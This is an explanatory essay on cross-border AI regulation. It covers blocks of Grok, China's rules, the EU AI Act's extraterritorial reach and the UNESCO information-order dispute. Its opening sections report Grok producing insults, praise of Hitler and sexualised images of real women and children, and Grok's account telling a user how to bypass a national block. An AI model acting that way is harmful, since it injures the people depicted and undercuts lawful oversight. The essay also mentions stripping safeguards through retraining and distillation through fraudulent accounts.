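Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, works in its own app and website and inside the social network X, where it answers users in public posts. In July 2025, soon after xAI had loosened Grok's instructions, it posted insults to President Erdoğan, religious values, and Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. On 9 July an Ankara court ordered the content blocked to protect public order, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison.

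Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, counted about fifty posts in the order. The transport minister said the authorities could block Grok completely if necessary, but the service stayed available. xAI was already removing some of Grok's posts after the chatbot had praised Hitler. The court could target individual posts because X had published them, much as a regulator can act against a single television programme. If Grok had written the same insults in a private chat, there would have been no public text to block.

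The January 2026 blocks covered the whole Grok chatbot. Users had discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women and children to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that makes online services responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia followed a day later under its communications law. The Malaysian regulator had sent notices to X and xAI earlier that month, and complained that the companies, in their replies, relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines blocked Grok a few days later.

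Internet providers carried out these blocks, so the governments did not need the company's consent. The blocks were easy to bypass. The Guardian reported that Malaysians could still reach Grok, and the chatbot's account on X replied to a user that a VPN or a different DNS setting would bypass the block.

On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and that it would geoblock the creation of such images where they were illegal. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access within two weeks. After X described its new safeguards in a letter, Indonesia restored access on 1 February and warned that it would block the service again if the abuse returned.

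| Government and service | Who had to act | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI | About 4 weeks, whole service |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | DeepSeek | App gone from stores, website open on the day of the order |
| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | DeepSeek, through the app stores | 72 days, new downloads only |
| Germany, DeepSeek, 2025 | Apple and Google | None by the end of 2025 |
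| Turkey, Grok, 2025 | X and internet providers | About 50 posts |
| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Internet providers | 12 days, whole chatbot |
| Indonesia, Grok, 2026 | Internet providers | 22 days, whole chatbot |

It is unclear how much the Asian blocks contributed to X's decision. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general announced another on the day of X's statement, and the European Commission was also pressing the company. But X had a clear interest in ending the blocks, because Indonesia is one of its larger markets and Musk's SpaceX held licences for its Starlink satellite service in Indonesia and Malaysia.

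Even a block that some users can evade can work as a bargaining tool. Casual users will not install a VPN to reach one chatbot among many, so the provider loses them, along with advertisers and subscribers. It can win them back by changing its product. This tactic works when the government wants a particular change and says what it is, but not when the provider earns nothing in the country or the government objects to the provider's nationality.

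### China's rules for foreign AI services

China excludes foreign chatbots permanently, by law and by technical means. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other bodies issued interim rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that undermines state power or national unity. Under Article 17, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

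Under Article 20, if a service from outside mainland China breaks Chinese law, the Cyberspace Administration notifies the relevant institutions, which must take "technical measures" against it. In practice, the national filtering system blocks the website. The Soviet draft convention of 1972 on satellite television would have allowed countermeasures in space, but Article 20 works through institutions inside China, where nobody disputes the government's power to enforce its laws.

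The Chinese authorities also used other control points. In early 2023 regulators reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT on their platforms, which cut off access through local products. Around the beginning of August, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store, telling developers that the apps lacked the necessary licences. Apple depends on China for sales and manufacturing, so it had far more reason to obey Beijing than Berlin, whose request was not binding.

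Hundreds of Chinese services have since completed the registration, but no leading American chatbot has. To offer AI functions on iPhones in China, Apple turned to the Chinese company Alibaba, although it used OpenAI's model elsewhere. This arrangement resembles the relay stations that Brazil proposed for satellite television in 1972.

China's rules exempt companies, universities and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public. These rules therefore don't stop a Chinese factory from using a foreign model for its own design work. The barrier is meant to control what the public reads and leaves industry more freedom.

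Enough people evade the barrier that resellers of ChatGPT accounts do business on Chinese shopping sites. But the system does not have to stop everyone. The registered domestic services are good and mostly free, so ordinary users have little reason to pay a reseller. Similarly, people in Singapore had less reason to evade its ban on satellite dishes because they could get foreign channels by cable.

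### Providers that refuse countries or owners

American companies have also refused to serve users in China. OpenAI's list of supported countries omits China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the company warns that it may suspend accounts used from places not on the list. American sanctions explain some of the omissions, but no law required OpenAI to refuse ordinary Chinese customers when it launched ChatGPT.

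OpenAI at first enforced its list of supported countries loosely, and Chinese developers used its models through its API. In June 2024 it told them that it would block traffic from unsupported countries starting 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies immediately offered to move OpenAI's customers to their own models. The block did not bind Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, which kept selling OpenAI models to business customers in China through its cloud.

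In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions from location to ownership. It stopped serving any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by owners from an unsupported country such as China, even if the company operates in Singapore or Europe. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help competitors and the Chinese military. An executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

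Ownership is harder to check than location. A large customer that signs a contract can produce its shareholder register, but someone who opens an account with an email address and a card provides no such record. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, to train their own models on the answers. The companies went through resellers that spread the requests over many accounts, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

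These figures are the best measurement of large-scale evasion by companies, as opposed to individuals with a VPN. The provider could eventually find the accounts because all the requests had to pass through its own servers. No receiving state has a comparable view of a foreign service's traffic.

The government of a provider's home country can also make it exclude customers, as the American order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. Anthropic probably could not have complied with a ban on foreign nationals by geoblocking, because an internet address indicates a user's location but not their nationality.

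A country that an AI provider refuses to serve has no procedure for objecting. Italy had to give reasons for its orders, and a court annulled one. OpenAI and Anthropic can exclude a country by changing their terms, and a university there can only look for another supplier.

### Open weights after a ban

For many excluded users, the alternative is an open-weight model. According to datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*, the free release of DeepSeek's models was one reason for the company's success. In the week of the Italian order, Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 on their own clouds. The Garante's order covered only the service that DeepSeek's two companies ran, so an Italian business could still lawfully use the same model from a European data centre.

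The Garante objected mainly to how DeepSeek handled users' data. A copy of the model running in a European data centre sends none of that data to China, so the Garante had little reason to see such copies as a failure of the ban. Open weights can remove the reason for a ban when a government objects to data flows.

Published models make the problem worse for a government that objects to what a model produces, because anyone can retrain them. A few weeks after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, Perplexity released a version retrained to answer questions on subjects that China censors. The Chinese authorities could block DeepSeek's service at home if it answered those questions, but they cannot stop an American company from altering a published model. Anyone can also remove a published model's safeguards against sexual or violent content. Ansari notes that retraining strips out the controls inside a model,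 though controls on the platform around it may survive.

The platforms where people exchange modified models are therefore the remaining control points, and payment firms have some influence over them. In May 2025 Civitai, an American site for sharing image models, banned content depicting real people under pressure from its payment processors. Users had made many models of real people to produce sexual images of actresses and other women. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of these models re-uploaded to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models.

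## Whose law applies when an AI system is run in one country and used in another?

Often the laws of both countries apply. The state where a provider is based can regulate it as a local company, and a growing number of states also apply their own law to foreign systems that are used or have effects within their borders. The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act can cover a system run entirely in India if a firm in France uses the output. However, the main duties for that kind of system begin only in December 2027, and the EU has few ways to enforce them in India.

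### The home state and the place of use

Under the first answer, a provider follows the law of its home state wherever its users are. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers of advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so this law affects models used around the world. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that a US state's laws may apply to systems used in the EU when the provider is headquartered in that state.

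The home state can enforce its law but has little reason to protect foreign users, because they do not vote in its elections. The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 protected American security by excluding foreign users. European television law reduces this problem by combining its country-of-origin rule with common standards. The United States, China and the EU have no comparable agreement on AI.

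Under the second answer, the law of the place where people use the system applies. This protects users better, but a provider with customers in a hundred countries may have to follow a hundred sets of laws. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists other possible criteria, including the location of the servers and of anyone the system's actions affect. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, who wrote the paper, expect AI systems to need location data, account information or contracts to work out which law governs a particular action. For example, an American AI agent that books a hotel in Portugal for a Canadian customer has links to three countries. Server location is the weakest of these criteria, since a provider can move its servers or send a request to whichever data centre has room.

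### How the EU's AI Act reaches foreign companies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes between providers, who develop a system or model and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use a system in their work rather than for purely personal purposes. Article 2 defines the Act's scope. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current wording.

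Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system or model in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. EU rules on toys and machinery have long used a similar test.

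Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the EU. Unusually, Article 2(1)(c) also covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Bartylla points out in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* that this provision applies to systems, not to general-purpose models. A company that never supplies its model in Europe therefore has no duties as a model provider there.

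Foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the EU, under Article 22 for high-risk systems and Article 54 for general-purpose models. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years, gives them to the authorities on request and answers official letters on the provider's behalf. It also has a limited supervisory role, because it must resign and tell the authorities why if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act.

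In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that the burden on companies was heavier than expected. The first four rows of this table apply in December 2026:

| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring |
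| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including the representative; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency: chatbots must identify themselves, and deployers must label deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" systems; generative systems already on the market by August must mark their output as artificial |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, including the representative |
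| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The nudification ban covers systems that make realistic sexual or nude images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Grok, which several Asian governments blocked in January 2026, resembles the second case. Article 2(1)(a) applies the ban to foreign providers that offer their systems in the EU.

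A business or public body breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making this material. Someone at home who makes such a picture of a neighbour is not a deployer, so the AI Act does not apply to that person and any prosecution depends on criminal law.

### Job applicants in France, a scoring system in India

Suppose a firm in Lyon sends its applicants' CVs to a contractor in Pune, which scores them with its AI system and returns a ranked list. Nobody in the EU receives the system, so the contractor does not place it on the EU market under Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act. But the Lyon firm uses the scores in France, so Article 2(1)(c) covers the contractor. Recital 22, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a similar arrangement, in which an EU company outsources work to a foreign operator, and gives preventing circumvention as the reason for covering it.

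The drafting is flawed because the definition of "provider" requires a company to place its system on the market or put it into service, and both terms refer to the EU. On a literal reading, a company whose output alone reaches Europe would not be a provider, and the reference to providers in Article 2(1)(c) would have no effect. A court is unlikely to accept that result. But the same problem affects the duty to appoint a representative before making a high-risk system "available on the Union market", and the Pune contractor could reasonably argue that it does not need one.

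The Lyon firm's position is also uncertain. If its staff log in to the system and set the criteria, the firm is a deployer in the EU, and the contractor has probably supplied the system there too. If the firm only buys a ranked list, it is harder to say that it uses the system "under its authority". EU data protection law and French anti-discrimination law apply to the firm either way.

The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a system can be high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final choice, as long as its output heavily influences who advances. The provider must then manage risks, check its data, keep technical records and allow human oversight. These duties do not apply to the contractor until December 2027, and a system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly.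 However, if the contractor also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, it would already be covered by the ban on doing so in the workplace, because the Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace.

Bartylla considers a company that uses AI at its headquarters outside the EU to choose staff for a job in the EU. He would first check whether another EU law on a similar risk, such as employment or data protection law, covers the activity, and then follow that law's territorial scope. This approach would make the rule more predictable, but no court has adopted it.

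### An open-weight model and a tourist's chatbot

If the Lyon firm instead downloads an open-weight model and builds its own scoring system, the result is clearer. The firm develops the system and puts it into service in France, so it is both provider and deployer and will carry the high-risk duties itself. The Act exempts free and open-source systems from many rules, but this exemption does not cover high-risk systems.

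The model's developer, perhaps a company in China, has fewer duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, putting a model on a public download site counts as placing it on the EU market. If the developer releases it under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and the information on its architecture and use, it needs no representative and no technical file for the authorities. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These exemptions don't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can also exclude the EU in its licence, in which case a company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider under the guidelines.

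The last case is a Canadian tourist in Paris who asks a question of a small Canadian chatbot that has no European customers. The tourist reads the answer in France, so on a literal reading of the EU AI Act, someone has used the output in the EU. White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) gives a harsher example, in which a foreign company's AI system generates a logo for a customer whose contract forbids using it in the EU. If the customer uses it there anyway, the law firm concluded, the company falls under the Act even though it did everything it reasonably could to prevent this.

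But Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used in the Union". A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot override it. In cases like this, Bartylla looks at where the affected person is, which would put the tourist's chatbot within the Act. He would excuse a provider that had taken all reasonable steps to keep its output out of the EU, such as displaying warnings.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) are milder. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not by itself bring a company into scope. That very probably excuses both the chatbot and the logo company. However, the guidelines do not bind courts, and they deal with the transparency duties. If the Canadian company started advertising in French cities and charging in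 euros, it would clearly be supplying the EU market.

It is also unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. This matters because the leading laboratories have stronger models than those they release. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read Article 2(1) as covering such use. The Act's exemptions for scientific research and for development before a product reaches the market count against these readings.

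### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This test is simpler than the EU's because it doesn't depend on where an AI system's "output" is used, but it is at least as broad. Companies must tell users about generative AI and label the content it generates. They have further duties for systems that affect people's lives or rights in fields such as health care and hiring.

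The Korean duty to appoint a local representative is much narrower than the European one. It applies to foreign companies without a Korean office that pass one of several thresholds, such as annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) or an average of a million Korean users a day. A small foreign developer is subject to the law but does not have to appoint a representative. If a representative breaks the law in carrying out its tasks, the foreign company is responsible. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine this small is unlikely to persuade a large company to appoint a representative, though the company may do so to keep good relations with the regulator.

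Vietnam's law on AI, in force since March 2026, requires foreign companies with high-risk systems to have a legal contact point in the country. If the system must be certified before use, they need either a commercial presence or an authorised representative.

A rule requiring a local office could conflict with trade agreements. The free trade agreement between South Korea and the United States, for example, prohibits either country from requiring the other's service companies to maintain a local office in order to serve customers across the border. A requirement to appoint a local agent is easier to defend but less useful to the regulator, because the agent need not hold any of the company's money.

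### Enforcement against a company with no local assets

A regulator usually can't collect a fine from a foreign company without the help of a court where the company has assets. American courts generally do not enforce other governments' fines. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, faced this problem in October 2025, when it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 under the Online Safety Act and 4chan refused to pay. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in Washington.

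The representative does not solve this problem. In 2021 the High Court in London held that a representative under data protection law was not liable for the foreign company's own breaches. The AI Act allows fines against representatives, but these are for neglecting their own tasks. The regulator does gain an address, a set of documents and a warning if the representative resigns.

Authorities achieve more by acting on companies within their reach. A French inspector can order the Lyon firm to stop using the Indian scores, and the contractor loses its customer without any proceedings in India. Under the AI Act, importers of high-risk systems will have to check before selling them that the foreign provider has appointed a representative and passed its conformity assessment. EU market surveillance law also lets authorities order internet companies to restrict access to a website if a product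 poses a serious risk and nothing else works. Such an order is binding, unlike the report that Berlin's data protection commissioner sent to Apple and Google about DeepSeek.

The Digital Omnibus also gave these powers to the Commission's AI Office, which has exclusive authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and over AI built into very large platforms. Grok fits both categories, so one office in Brussels supervises it instead of twenty-seven national authorities. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office must say within four months whether it will. For banned practices, the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These fines are a strong deterrent only for companies with European customers.

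### Objections to laws that reach abroad

Companies complain that place-of-use laws impose conflicting duties on them, and their main example is copyright. Two American judges ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use in the cases before them, while EU law lets rights holders opt out of commercial text and data mining. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, and its preamble says this applies wherever the training took place. But copyright is territorial, so copying in California does not infringe French copyright. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, asks whether a company that obeyed the law where it trained its model can still release it in Europe. Preiss (2025), in *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality*, reported a warning from the think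 tank that published Quintais's paper that the rule may prove unenforceable.

The EU can answer that it only sets a condition for selling in Europe and does not punish the copying in California. A company can also obey both laws by respecting the opt-outs everywhere, which American law allows, though this costs money and may reduce the system's quality. Laws conflict directly when one state forbids what another requires. For example, an EU authority may require a Chinese provider to hand over its system's records, but Chinese law prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement authorities without official approval. The provider must then get that approval, break one of the laws or leave the EU market.

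The burden on small providers is a better objection to the AI Act than to the Korean law. A large company can employ lawyers in Brussels, but a small one abroad may block European users instead. The Omnibus extended some relief for small firms to medium-sized ones. Most AI also falls outside the Act's transparency and high-risk categories, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* repeats an estimate that 85 percent of systems have no duties under the Act. But a small provider still needs legal advice to learn whether its system is one of them.

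The US government objects to foreign digital rules for their effect on speech as well as their cost. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules and fines burden American companies. That August the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned American technology firms that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign laws might violate US consumer protection law. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country for allegedly pressing platforms to suppress American opinions. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind the Digital Services Act.

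Reuters reported in February 2026 that the State Department was developing a portal, freedom.gov, where people in Europe and elsewhere could see material that their governments had banned, including alleged hate speech and terrorist propaganda. Officials had discussed a VPN function that would make visitors appear to be in the United States. The portal was still only planned, according to the report, and its launch had been delayed. The department denied having a programme to circumvent censorship specifically in Europe, but said that spreading tools such as VPNs was a priority.

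American officials have a point about worldwide effects. It is often cheaper for a company to change its product once than to keep a separate version for each country. If a foreign regulator makes a provider retrain a model, Americans may get different answers too. But labels, filters and refusals can differ by country. X, for example, promised to geoblock Grok's undressing function where it was illegal. The objection is therefore much stronger against rules on training than against rules on what a service does for local users.

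The charge of censorship is a weak account of the AI Act, which mostly concerns documents, testing and disclosure, not opinions. The nudification ban does restrict what a system may produce, but the US Congress also made it a crime in 2025 to publish intimate deepfakes without consent. American law has not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do, in a case about a teenager's suicide. The charge fits China's rule that AI services uphold "core socialist values" much better.

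The basic defence of place-of-use laws is that a state may regulate what people use on its territory, even if the maker is abroad. A Chinese toy maker has to meet European safety rules to sell in Europe, and few would say that this amounts to Europe governing China. The United States relies on the same principle. In January 2025 its Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, citing the data the app collects on Americans.

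The defence works only as long as the state confines its demands to its own territory. In 2000 a Paris court ordered the American company Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi objects. Yahoo had already removed most such objects from its auctions for everyone when a Californian judge declared the order unenforceable in the United States, a ruling that an appeal court later set aside on other grounds. The EU's Court of Justice was more careful in 2019, when it held that EU law required Google to remove search links about a person only for searches from the EU, not worldwide. Applied to AI, that principle would let France demand changes to a service for users in France but not for users in the United States. Article 2(1)(c) exceeds this limit if courts follow its literal wording, but not if they accept the Commission's reading.

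### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, which produced the 1989 television convention, opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Britain, the EU and the United States were among the first to sign. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, at least three of them members of the Council, have ratified it. The United States signed under President Biden, but signing alone does not bind it.

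The parties agree to keep AI consistent with human rights throughout its design and use. They must assess risks, consider banning uses they find incompatible with human rights, and give people whose rights an AI system significantly affects enough information to contest its decisions. These duties apply to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other private companies, each party may either apply the convention's rules or take other suitable measures. This choice helped to bring in the United States, whose negotiators did not want the convention to bind private companies directly. The convention does not cover national defence.

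The convention has no rule on which country's law governs a system used across borders. Unlike the television convention, it does not require parties to admit one another's services or give them a procedure for suspending one. Parties instead share information about AI's significant effects on human rights and settle disagreements by negotiation or other peaceful means, including through a conference of the parties. In the French example, the convention would give the applicant in Lyon little beyond what EU law already provides, and it would give France a forum for complaints about the contractor in Pune only if India joined.

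## What became of the wider UN dispute over information, and does it bear on the UN's AI talks?

The wider dispute ended without a settlement. In the 1970s developing countries asked UNESCO to correct what they saw as Western control of the world's news. UNESCO's members passed general resolutions, the United States and Britain left the organisation, and UNESCO dropped the project in 1989. Many of the same countries now bring a similar complaint about foreign AI companies to the UN, but they mostly ask for access to the technology and help in using it. The UN's new forums on AI cannot make binding rules.

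### What developing countries asked for

The campaign for a New World Information and Communication Order began in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly former colonies that had joined neither Cold War alliance. Its main complaint was about news agencies, and satellite television was a small part of it. Newspapers in Africa and Asia got most of their foreign news, often including news about neighbouring countries, from the American agencies Associated Press and United Press International, Britain's Reuters and France's Agence France-Presse.

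Mustapha Masmoudi, a Tunisian official who became the campaign's best-known spokesman, said the big agencies accounted for almost 80 percent of the world's news. He claimed that they devoted only 20 to 30 percent of their coverage to developing countries, where about three quarters of humanity lived. The figures were rough, but few people denied that news travelled mostly one way. Masmoudi wanted a right of reply to inaccurate foreign reports, a code of ethics for journalists and a fairer division of radio frequencies.

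Christol recalls that in 1948, on an American initiative, UNESCO's members recommended that states recognise their citizens' right to listen freely to foreign broadcasts. Decolonisation then changed the membership. In 1976 Eastern European governments, with support from developing countries, proposed a declaration on the mass media that would have made states responsible for the international activities of all media under their jurisdiction. The American delegate objected that its sponsors regarded the media as "a political arm of the State". The conference postponed the matter, and the declaration members adopted in 1978 left out state responsibility.

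### What the MacBride Commission recommended

In 1977 UNESCO's director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, appointed a sixteen-member commission to study the problem. Its chairman was Seán MacBride, a former Irish foreign minister who had helped found Amnesty International. Its members included Masmoudi, the novelist Gabriel García Márquez, the American journalist Elie Abel and Sergei Losev, who ran the Soviet news agency TASS.

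The commission published *Many Voices, One World* in 1980, with 82 recommendations. It advised developing countries to build their own news agencies, broadcasters and training schools, and rich countries to share technology and lower the cost of sending news. It wanted radio frequencies and satellite orbits shared more equitably among countries, a process the ITU had begun in 1977 by allotting orbital positions for television satellites in advance. It also proposed limiting the concentration of media ownership and reducing the media's dependence on advertising.

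Several recommendations would have restrained governments instead of companies. The commission called for an end to censorship and for foreign correspondents to have access to unofficial as well as official sources. It declined to propose special protection for journalists, because somebody would then have to decide who was a journalist, which could lead to licensing. Abel objected that the commission had seen no evidence that commercial motives necessarily harmed communication. Losev objected that censorship was a matter for each country's own law.

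UNESCO's General Conference met in Belgrade that autumn and agreed by consensus on a list of principles for the new order. The list included both correcting imbalances and press freedom, but no way to reconcile them. Members also set up the International Programme for the Development of Communication to pay for equipment and training. American delegates had offered this kind of practical help in place of rules for the media.

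### The withdrawals and what remained

In February 1981 a UNESCO meeting in Paris discussed a consultant's plan for an international body that would issue identity cards to journalists and could withdraw them. UNESCO did not adopt the plan, but it alarmed Western news organisations. That May about sixty of their representatives met at Talloires in France and declared that they opposed licensing journalists and any international code of conduct. In 1982 the US Congress threatened to withhold money from UNESCO if it licensed or censored journalists.

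In December 1983 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave UNESCO. It accused the organisation of politicising its work, of hostility to free markets and a free press, and of letting its budget grow unchecked. When it left at the end of 1984, UNESCO lost a quarter of its income. Britain followed a year later. In 1989, under a new director-general, Federico Mayor, members adopted a communication strategy based on the free flow of information and independent media, and stopped pursuing the new order.

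Britain rejoined UNESCO in 1997 and the United States in 2003. The United States left again in 2018, rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave on 31 December 2026.

The development programme continued after the dispute, but it has raised only about $120 million since 1980, less than $3 million a year. The campaign had more success with its cultural demands. In 2005 UNESCO's members voted 148 to 2 to adopt a convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, with the United States and Israel against. France and Canada, which had taken a middle position on satellite television, led the effort. The convention confirms that its parties may support their own film, music and broadcasting, but does not release them from their other treaties. The UN also held a World Summit on the Information Society in 2003 and 2005, and an annual forum in Geneva continues its work.

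### Why the new order failed

American officials and news organisations said that the order would give governments an excuse for censorship. This criticism was unfair to the MacBride Commission, which had recommended abolishing censorship, and UNESCO never adopted a licensing scheme. But the fear was reasonable about many of the order's supporters, including the Soviet Union, which helped to lead the campaign while jamming foreign radio. A UNESCO study that Christol quotes defined the order as an exchange in which states with "complete sovereign control of resources" take part as independent members. The definition leaves out journalists and audiences. Christol concluded that it conflicted with the individual's right to information in Article 19 of the Universal Declaration.

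Schoemaker (2026), a researcher at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, puts more weight on the companies in *Past Debates Over Satellite Broadcasting Hold Lessons for Dialogues on AI*. He argues that the Reagan administration acted in line with news agencies, broadcast networks and media conglomerates that stood to lose from any international rules, and that they defended concentrated corporate power in the name of free flow. The news companies certainly campaigned hard. The National News Council, an American press watchdog, found that US newspapers covered the Belgrade conference almost entirely as a threat to the press and largely ignored the rest of UNESCO's work.

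But corporate interests do not explain why only some Western governments left UNESCO. France stayed, although Agence France-Presse was one of the four dominant news agencies, and so did West Germany, Canada and Japan. The American government's own advisory commission on UNESCO voted against leaving, and a British parliamentary committee also advised against it. The dispute over news made withdrawal popular in both countries, but the Reagan administration also distrusted UN agencies in general, and the British government complained mainly about management and spending.

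Schoemaker's other explanation is that the campaign depended on a single intergovernmental forum, which powerful states could discredit and abandon. The record partly contradicts this. Christol, writing in 1981, described the UN's outer space committee, the ITU and UNESCO as working on the same issues. UNESCO was the only one of the three that Americans had thought of leaving. The United States stayed in the ITU even though its 1977 plan largely confined satellite television to national beams, and it stayed in the UN after losing the 1982 vote on satellite principles.

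The difference came more from what each organisation gave its members than from the number of forums. A country that leaves the ITU loses protection for its frequencies and satellites, whereas the United States lost very little by leaving UNESCO. The campaign's supporters had enough votes to pass resolutions, but they could not make private agencies change their coverage, and rich countries did not pay for alternatives on the scale that Masmoudi and MacBride had in mind. The supporters also disagreed about whether the order should restrain governments as well as companies.

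### Schoemaker's parallel with AI

Schoemaker argues that the dispute has returned in new terms. A few American and Chinese corporations now control the cloud computing, the leading AI models and the training data, as a few wire services once controlled the news. Developing countries again depend on systems they did not build, under norms they did not set. Like the demand for a new information order, he writes, "digital sovereignty" brings together people with different aims, including storing data at home, security and economic development. He thinks the concerns of the 1970s were right but the method was wrong.

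He is one of several writers who connect the two periods. He cites Robin Mansell and Kaarle Nordenstreng, who wrote in 2006 that the old tensions had moved into new institutions without being resolved, and Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who describe the collection of personal data as a new form of colonialism. In 2022 Wanshu Cong and Johannes Thumfart traced Chinese ideas of digital sovereignty to both anti-colonial and authoritarian thinking.

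The old charge of censorship has also returned. *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI’s Future*, published in April 2024 by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, describes "AI sovereignty" as an extension of the doctrine China used to justify its control of the internet. It warns that China will use the idea to help other authoritarian governments with surveillance. The evidence about China's practice is strong, but it is a weaker guide to countries such as Kenya or Uruguay, whose governments may want local data centres and models in their own languages without wanting to censor anyone.

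Schoemaker proposes spreading the debate over many forums in which companies, technical experts and civil society take part alongside governments. His model is a working group on data governance under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, where non-governmental members help define contested terms such as digital sovereignty. He also wants a "citizens track" at the UN's AI dialogue and at the AI summit that Switzerland will host in 2027, so that affected workers and users in poorer countries can counterbalance the companies.

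The second proposal, a citizens track, addresses a real imbalance. In July 2026 the ITU and its partners launched an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 members, including heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Ordinary users have no comparable place. But a citizens track would let people be heard without giving them any means to make a company or a government comply, and the campaign of the 1970s already had many hearings. Adding forums also carries a risk, because a powerful state can work mainly in the one that suits it.

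### What the UN's AI forums can decide

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, without the split seen in the 1982 vote. Agreement was easier because states did not have to accept any rule under the resolution. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) notes that the Dialogue is not a regulatory body.

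According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The ITU reported that one of the two chairs, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, hoped the session would produce "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. The session instead ended in a summary that the chairs wrote themselves, so no government had to approve its wording.

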